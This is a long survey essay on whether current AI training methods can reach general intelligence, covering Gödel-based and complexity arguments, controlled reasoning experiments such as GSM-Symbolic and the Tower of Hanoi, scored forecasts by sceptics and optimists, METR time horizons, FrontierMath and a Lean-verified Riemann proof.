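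A similar argument applies to people. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but this does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. A program that queries an AI about whether the program itself will ever stop illustrates the idea. If the AI answers that it will stop, the program runs forever, and if the AI gives any other answer, the program stops. An AI that never makes a false claim therefore has to answer "I don't know". A person who trusts the AI never to be wrong can work out that the program stops, but the AI cannot say so without being wrong.

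The argument in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* holds under the paper's definitions, but those definitions require a human-level reasoner to solve every problem of the relevant kind that people can solve, including problems built around its own answers. The argument relies on one such problem, which another AI could solve as easily as a person could. The paper therefore bears more on whether people should trust a system completely than on whether it could do most of the intellectual work people do.

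*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness directly to LLMs, including those paired with software that checks their output. Unlike Lucas, the paper accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite formal system.

Penrose also thinks that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects inside brain cells. This claim about physics and biology could be true even though the argument from Gödel fails, but few neuroscientists accept it.

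In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is a complex system, open to its surroundings and constantly changing in ways that no fixed set of equations can capture. Because computers can only run mathematical models, and no adequate model of such a system is possible, they conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence. Their argument does not rely on Gödel. They also reject definitions of intelligence based on reward, such as Legg and Hutter's, because, they say, these cannot describe even the behaviour of insects.

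Even if nobody can predict a brain in detail, it might still be possible to build something equally capable. A computer cannot forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year, but it can simulate realistic weather. Similarly, an AGI would have to answer a question sensibly, but not exactly as a particular person would have. It also might not work like a brain at all, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

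Landgrebe and Smith reply that training only fits a mathematical function to past examples, and that this function will fail when circumstances change. This is a serious concern, but it is a prediction about generalisation that experiments can test. In 2019 they also argued that no computer could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, but later evidence counts against this. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could still object that five minutes is too short.

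### Whether the arguments would also rule out human learning

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers every method of learning, including whatever method children use. No child could learn from an arbitrary distribution, yet children do learn to behave like people. The theorem does not establish how hard it is to find a good starting point for learning. A defender might say that hundreds of millions of years of evolution supplied most of what children need, and that no engineer could feasibly repeat the process, but that is an empirical claim.

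The compounding-error formula would rule out most long pieces of human reasoning. A mathematician with a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable slip on each line would almost never finish a correct 1,000-line proof. Mathematicians do much better because they reread their work and show it to colleagues. The empirical question is therefore how many errors remain after a person or a machine has checked the work. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's proof would also apply to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Kalai and colleagues' result applies to anyone who guesses a birthday instead of admitting they don't know it.

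Neither Bender and Koller's argument nor LeCun's comparison rules out human learning, because children see, touch and act as well as hear words. Both depend on the empirical premise that current training provides no adequate substitute for that experience, and this premise has become less certain as developers have added images, sound and interaction.

Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith deliberately exempt people from the limits they claim for machines. Lucas's argument depends on human mathematicians knowing that they are consistent, which is doubtful. Penrose's requires physics that no computer can simulate, and Landgrebe and Smith's requires that general intelligence cannot be engineered without an accurate model of a brain. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, so Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why training could not produce general intelligence in the same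 way.

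## Controlled experiments on reasoning and generalisation

Landgrebe and Smith predict that a trained system will fail when circumstances change. Experimenters can test this directly by taking a kind of problem that a model solves well, changing something that shouldn't matter, and checking whether the model still gets it right. They may change the problem's surface (its names, numbers or wording), its length, or its novelty (how far it is from anything in the training data), but they keep the logic the same. Someone who understands how to find the cost of four pens at £3 each can also find the cost of seven hats at £12 each. If a model can solve only the pen problem, it has probably matched it to a question in its training data.

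A lower score can also have more mundane causes. Bigger numbers make the arithmetic harder, longer problems give more chances for error, and new wording may be ambiguous. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on identical questions. Careful experimenters therefore run the original questions twice to measure this random variation, and ideally also give the changed questions to people.

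Even a clean result shows only that one model's score on the original questions overstated its ability. A child who can add 12 and 13 but not 17 and 18 has not yet learned to carry, but this doesn't show that schools cannot teach it. A failure shows a limit of the training method only if it persists across several generations of models, or if someone can explain why more training could not remove it.

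### School mathematics with the details changed

GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also wrote versions with extra clauses that add steps to the problem, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but makes no difference to the answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

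| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 75 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. Several models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, though some weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current LLMs cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their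 training data.

The changed names and numbers give this conclusion little support. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. But if a model has a 79 per cent chance of getting each question right, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100}} \approx 4.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79 per cent and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so they varied less than this simple model predicts.

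The evidence for a fall in the average score is also weaker than it first seemed. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the fall is not statistically significant under one group of critics' assumptions, though they do not share those assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant effect in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which explained part or all of the fall in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

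The extra clauses change the logic of the problem. In one example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 under two rates. With a third rate and a discount for large bills, it costs $18, and the solver has more to work out. A lower score is therefore to be expected, although o1-preview's score barely fell.

The irrelevant clauses lowered even o1-preview's score by 19 points. Some of these clauses are a little unfair. One question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the models left out the donated food. People usually assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, so some people might leave out the donated food too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores for people. The answer about the kiwis is hard to defend in this way, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

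Newer tests have found smaller effects of the same kind. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded premises without changing their logic, much as "A is in front of B" can become "B is behind A". GPT-5 scored 94.1 per cent on the original problems and 95.0 per cent when given them again. Changing the order of the premises made almost no difference, but rewording all of them reduced the score to 82.4 per cent. With the same rewording, the older GPT-4.1 fell from 93.1 to 84.1 per cent. Because the experimenters measured random variation, this is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the original GSM-Symbolic result. It gives no sign that GPT-5 was less sensitive than GPT-4.1.

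*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5 on syllogisms, which are arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". With long strings of random symbols in place of A, B and C, GPT-5 made every decision correctly, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. With single words, it got both the decision and the explanation right 93.4 per cent of the time. This shows that a correct answer can come with bad reasoning, but a test of two GPT-5 models falls far short of establishing the title's claim. Content also affects how people reason. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and his colleagues, people accepted 71 per cent of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones.

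### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported the best-known experiment on problem length in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They gave models four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. Most of the tests compared two models that use extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that do not. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle.

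In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $N$ discs, the player moves the top $N-1$ out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the $N-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves therefore slightly more than doubles with each disc:

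$$T(N) = 2\,T(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

The reasoning models' accuracy was nearly perfect with five discs and began to collapse with seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better. Extended reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model failed completely on the hardest ones. Shojaee and colleagues also report two results that are harder to explain. Near the point of collapse, the models began to generate fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. When the prompt contained the complete method for solving the puzzle, so that the models only had to follow it, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

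Some of the collapse follows from the number of moves that long puzzles require. The last two columns of this table assume that every move is equally likely to be right and that one wrong move ruins the solution, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
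| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A solver that is equally reliable on every move would still go from mostly succeeding to almost always failing with three more discs. So an abrupt collapse does not by itself show that the solver has stopped reasoning. However, a constant error rate does not fit all of the Apple data. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 discs but before move 50 with 12, and a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both.

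### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of 32,767 moves cannot fit into 64,000 tokens, and the largest puzzle whose solution fits has 12 or 13 discs. Some models had also stopped deliberately, including one that wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

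This objection is a good one for the largest puzzles, and a revised version of the Apple paper drops everything above 12 discs. But it does not explain the collapse at eight discs, where the final list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much space they have. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move in an eight-disc puzzle typically came at around move 40. Stopping early to save space would leave the list unfinished, but it would not explain an illegal move partway through.

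Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all of the programs worked, though Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting a model use a program tells us nothing about its reasoning, just as a teacher learns nothing about a student's ability from an integral done with software. They have a point, especially since the program for this puzzle appears in many textbooks. But if the question is whether current methods can produce a system that does people's intellectual work, a program is a good way to generate 32,767 moves, and most people would make a mistake writing them out by hand.

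Lawsen's other objection was more damaging. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple team had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and gave the models zero for not solving them. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and notes that the models already failed with three pairs, which need just 11 crossings.

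Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making 10 attempts at each size. Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two and reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but it still struggled when four or five pairs had a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time, which needs no planning after the first few crossings. This solution takes 197 crossings, so the result does show that a model can produce nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern is simple.

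To avoid output limits on the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of Gemini working together did worse, often moving the same discs back and forth without finishing. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models played through a simulated puzzle one move at a time, and this did not delay the collapse in performance either. Output limits were therefore not the main reason for failure at eight discs.

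### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to complete the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each request, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The software repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because in these cases the model's reasoning had often gone wrong.

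If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case, a lead of $k$ votes gives the chance of completing $s$ moves as

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If the model makes one error in 1,000 answers, the chance of a perfect solution is practically zero without voting and about 99.9 per cent when the winning answer must lead by three votes. The method works only if errors are mostly independent, since voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

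The result shows that a system built from an ordinary LLM can carry out a very long procedure exactly. It shows little about whether a model can find a solution by itself, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task. Supplying the strategy had not been enough in Apple's experiment, and neither had asking for a few moves at a time in the Gemini one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy, asked for one move at a time, and added a way of catching errors. Much of their system's success came from the harness, which an argument about the network alone would leave out.

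### Long problems on newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and tested newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The newer models could handle larger puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they still collapsed eventually. Utsho and colleagues assumed that a system that really reasons would decline gradually and that one relying on pattern matching would collapse abruptly. But they also note that the probability of solving the Tower of Hanoi is roughly $p^{2^N-1}$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each move right and $N$ is the number of disks. This probability falls abruptly for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, so the collapse they observed cannot distinguish between their two explanations.

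*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort. The test varies the number of reasoning steps a problem requires, called its depth. Without tools, each model got 3 out of 100 answers right at a depth of 127. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus none, about what a trivial guessing strategy would achieve. When the model could write and run code, it got 44 out of 50 right.

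Extended reasoning helps a great deal on simpler chains. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which of up to 144 items belong together from a list of links between them. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, failed badly as the lists grew. Gemini 3 Flash, also without it, was wrong up to about 22 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which uses extended reasoning, was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, though its errors increased with the length of the chain.

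Models can also carry out a few reasoning steps without writing them down. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a representation of Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it answered this question. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered Sacramento, so it had not just memorised the answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in a January 2026 post, cited in *Think Fast* (2026), that recent models could follow two or three such links without written reasoning. These results show that models can combine facts internally, but over far fewer than 127 steps.

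### Orbits without gravity

A model that predicts well need not have learned why its predictions are right. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict where a planet would go next. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

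$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The law applies to planets, comets and cannonballs alike, so a model that had learned it could handle many situations that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. They trained the model a little further on a few examples of a new quantity, the force on a planet, and looked at how it extended them to other cases. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, it should have needed very few examples to get the other forces right. The forces it predicted did not follow the law, even though it predicted the orbits well. The same probe on the board game Othello suggested that models grouped positions more by which moves were legal next than by the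 rest of the board.

The experiment refutes the simple argument that accurate prediction requires an understanding of the causes. It is weaker evidence that a transformer cannot learn the causes. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Anyone with a long enough record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict later positions without knowing anything about forces, so the training task hardly required the model to learn about them.

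*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this explanation. When the model could look back over many earlier positions, it learned the geometry of the orbit, as Kepler had. When it could see only a few, it learned something like Newton's account. This makes sense, because with only two recent positions a good prediction needs the acceleration $a$ that gravity causes:

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

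Here $x_t$ is the position at time $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. The researchers also had to help the model treat nearby positions as nearby, which it had not fully learned from the original data, and to keep small errors from growing. A transformer can therefore learn a Newtonian model of orbits, but in this experiment the researchers already knew the answer and chose the conditions that led to it.

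### Evidence of internal models

Other experiments have found that networks do learn some of the structure behind their data. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could tell from the network's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. They also removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the remaining games still almost always predicted legal moves in the removed ones.

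In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. It saw 30 per cent of the possible sums during training. At first it memorised them and failed on the others, but after much more training it got nearly all of the others right. They found that the network had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them using trigonometry, which works for every sum, including those not seen in training.

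The Othello results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that information about the board was present in the network and affected its moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses the whole board as its starting point when it learns something new, and found that it mostly does not. A network could represent the board accurately and still fail to use that representation for a new task.

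### Written reasoning outside the training data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a leading model's training data contain, so it is difficult to tell whether a test problem is new to the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by training language models from scratch on artificial data. The experimenters then changed the task, the length of the reasoning, or the format of the question, one at a time. Suppose a model has separately learned to replace each letter of a word with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet and to move the last letter of a word to the front. A test that changes the task could ask it to do one and then the other.

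The models reasoned well on problems like those in training, but their written steps became unreliable when the problems differed. The paper concludes that such reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Because the researchers controlled the training data, the experiments are unusually good evidence about cause and effect. That control also limits what the result shows about current systems, because a small model trained on only a few artificial operations has had little opportunity to learn a general way of combining them. Leading models have been trained on a very wide range of problems, and reinforcement learning has rewarded them for reaching correct answers by whatever steps worked. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were designed to be unfamiliar, is hard to explain if written reasoning fails whenever a problem is new.

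### Which failures have lasted

| Failure | First reported | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New names and numbers in school mathematics | 2024 | Significant in only 8 of 20 models |
| Irrelevant clauses | 2024 | Apparently no published retest on the leading models of 2026 |
| River crossing | 2025 | Gone in most solvable versions, but not with four or five pairs and a boat for three |
| Long exact procedures without tools | 2025 | Still present in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, though newer models get further on several puzzles |
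| Orbits without gravity | 2025 | Gone when researchers adjusted the model and its inputs |
| Written reasoning outside the training data | 2025 | Apparently no equivalent test on a large model with known training data |

Some other failures have nearly disappeared. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5 misjudge what a character believed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that newer models were close to perfect on a set of short stories that test such judgements, with a few mistakes about sarcasm and double bluffs. Psychologists have used such stories for decades, so the models may have seen some in training, and new stories would be a better test.

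*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 formal logic proofs with missing parts to fill in. The models' written reasoning covered which assumptions were in force and which rules applied. The paper concludes that they were not simply matching patterns, though it allows that they might only be simulating deliberation. Their main difficulty was now keeping proofs consistent over hundreds of steps, rather than getting individual steps right. Progress was also uneven. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on one measure of accuracy but got only half of GPT-5.2's score on a stricter one, although the test had just 50 problems.

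Models are still bad at carrying out hundreds of exact steps without tools, but so are people, and both do much better with a computer. If AGI means doing the intellectual work that people do, with the tools people use, this failure is not a serious obstacle to reaching it with current methods. Models' lasting sensitivity to wording is more worrying, because a model that misreads a question will write code that solves the wrong problem. GPT-5 lost about 12 points when the premises changed form. If later models lose as much on the same test and people do not, the sceptics will have found a weakness that scaling does not easily remove.

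## How deployed systems have fared against the sceptics' predictions

A dated prediction tests a theory better than an explanation given after a model has failed, because the forecaster has to commit before the system exists. But nobody can score a prediction that lacks a clear outcome or a deadline, and some of the most famous ones lack both.

### What the sceptics predicted

In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an article in Nautilus called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that bigger networks were not gaining real comprehension, that the trends known as scaling laws might stop holding, and that researchers should combine networks with programs that manipulate symbols. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong, since GPT-4 came out a year later and much stronger systems have followed. It could also have meant that networks alone would never be trustworthy,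 but that claim is too vague to score because the article gave no date or test that could refute it.

Marcus soon became more specific. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged him to back this with money. Marcus had listed five tasks and predicted that AI would manage at most two of them by 2029:

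- follow a film
- follow a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not take the bet. The January 2025 forecasts on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* included a 96 per cent chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030.

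Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, did bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out the terms. AI has until the end of 2027 to do eight of ten tasks. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning for the bet to be even. The list includes four of the original five tasks, all but the cooking. Among the others are mastering a new video game within hours and writing legal briefs that cite no invented cases. Three are much harder: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human help. AI must do at least one of these three for Brundage to win, since there are only seven other tasks. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

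In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text contains this information. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions of this kind. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That prediction remains open.

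François Chollet's best-known numerical prediction, made in December 2024, was that OpenAI's o3 might score under 30 per cent on the unreleased ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3 per cent. Chollet also said that a smart person would score over 95 per cent, but the people tested averaged about 60.

Other sceptics doubted only the timing. In 2022, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the end of 2025. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included high scores on the MATH and APPS benchmarks, a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) Grand Challenge, a robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Models passed 90 per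 cent on MATH in 2024 and reached the IMO's gold-medal standard in 2025. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore appear to have lost, although the Grand Challenge had its own rules about formal proofs. No robot was close to meeting the dishwashing condition.

### What the optimists predicted

Optimists' failed predictions are just as easy to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and counted four as missed. The fifth, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months. His forecast was premature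 but may not prove far off, since Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's own merged code. The site also counts Sam Altman's forecast of agents joining the workforce in 2025 as a miss, but he said only that they "may" do so and "materially change" companies' output, which is too vague to score.

Musk forecast in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet against this, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* scores Musk's forecast as mostly false. It also scores the programmer Victor Taelin's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 as false. Taelin had defined AGI as an AI that can prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can, and an AI that could do nothing else might meet that definition.

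Some optimists were too cautious. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 90 per cent chance that by March 2027 agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people at least eight hours. METR's estimates passed that mark about a year early.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Hinton | AI outperforms radiologists within about five years | Failed |
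| Jan 2022 | LeCun | Text alone never teaches a model that objects move with a table | Failed |
| Mar 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Too vague |
| 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu | At most one listed milestone by the end of 2025 | Failed on most readings |
| 2022 | Marcus | At most two of five tasks by 2029 | Open, but doing badly |
| 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Failed |
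| 2024 | Marcus | The opposite of Musk's forecast | Upheld |
| Before 2025 | Taelin | AGI, meaning his own skill at proofs, by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| Dec 2024 | Chollet | o3 may score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | Upheld |
| Dec 2024 | Marcus | Fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Jan 2025 | LeCun | LLMs no longer central within five years | Open |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Too vague |
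| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90 per cent of code within six months | Failed |
| Undated | Khoja | Eight-hour software tasks by March 2027 | Upheld early |

These are famous forecasts, not a random sample, so the totals mean little. The sceptics did best when they predicted that a particular product or year would disappoint, and worst when they predicted what neural networks could never learn. The optimists tended to expect whole professions to change quickly, but such change depends on much more than what a model can do.

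### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are probably the most cited evidence of rapid progress. METR gives models software and research tasks, times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and its 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In METR's January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other groups later estimated a doubling time closer to four months.

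METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. Measuring it requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR has few that are long enough. If METR had ten 30-hour tasks and a model had exactly a 50 per cent chance of passing each, the model could easily pass anywhere from two to eight, so METR could not tell whether its horizon was well below or well above 30 hours. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, which makes them easier for AI than much of what people do at work.

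Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. METR first published a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which imply $b \approx 0.58$. On the same curve, its horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and only 7 seconds at 99 per cent. The last figure is far outside what METR can measure, and a few faulty tasks could distort it badly, but it shows why a model can look impressive in a demonstration and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

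The gap may amount to a delay of about 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and going from 27 minutes to 289 takes about 3.4 doublings. By the same reasoning, 99 per cent reliability would lag about four years behind 50 per cent. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, which nobody has established for high reliability.

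### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao said that its hardest problems would probably resist AI for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, an even harder set of 50 research-level problems, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, less than two years after Tao's prediction, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected Tier 4 set, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

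The comparison is imperfect because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected tier has only 43 problems. OpenAI also paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch held some back. None of this comes close to explaining a rise of more than 90 points. But the test covers only problems that people had already solved and whose answers software can check.

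### Who has checked the Riemann proof

The proof announced by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge on 20 November 2026 avoids the second limitation. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, and it is equivalent to a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate, then for some constant $C$

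$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for every $x$ from 2 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is wrong by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error can never become much worse than this pattern suggests.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The verification could still fail if the code stated the wrong theorem, did not compile, proved something other than the stated theorem, or exploited a bug in the kernel. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks for all four problems. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's standard library, Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the theorem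 matched the statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the announcement.

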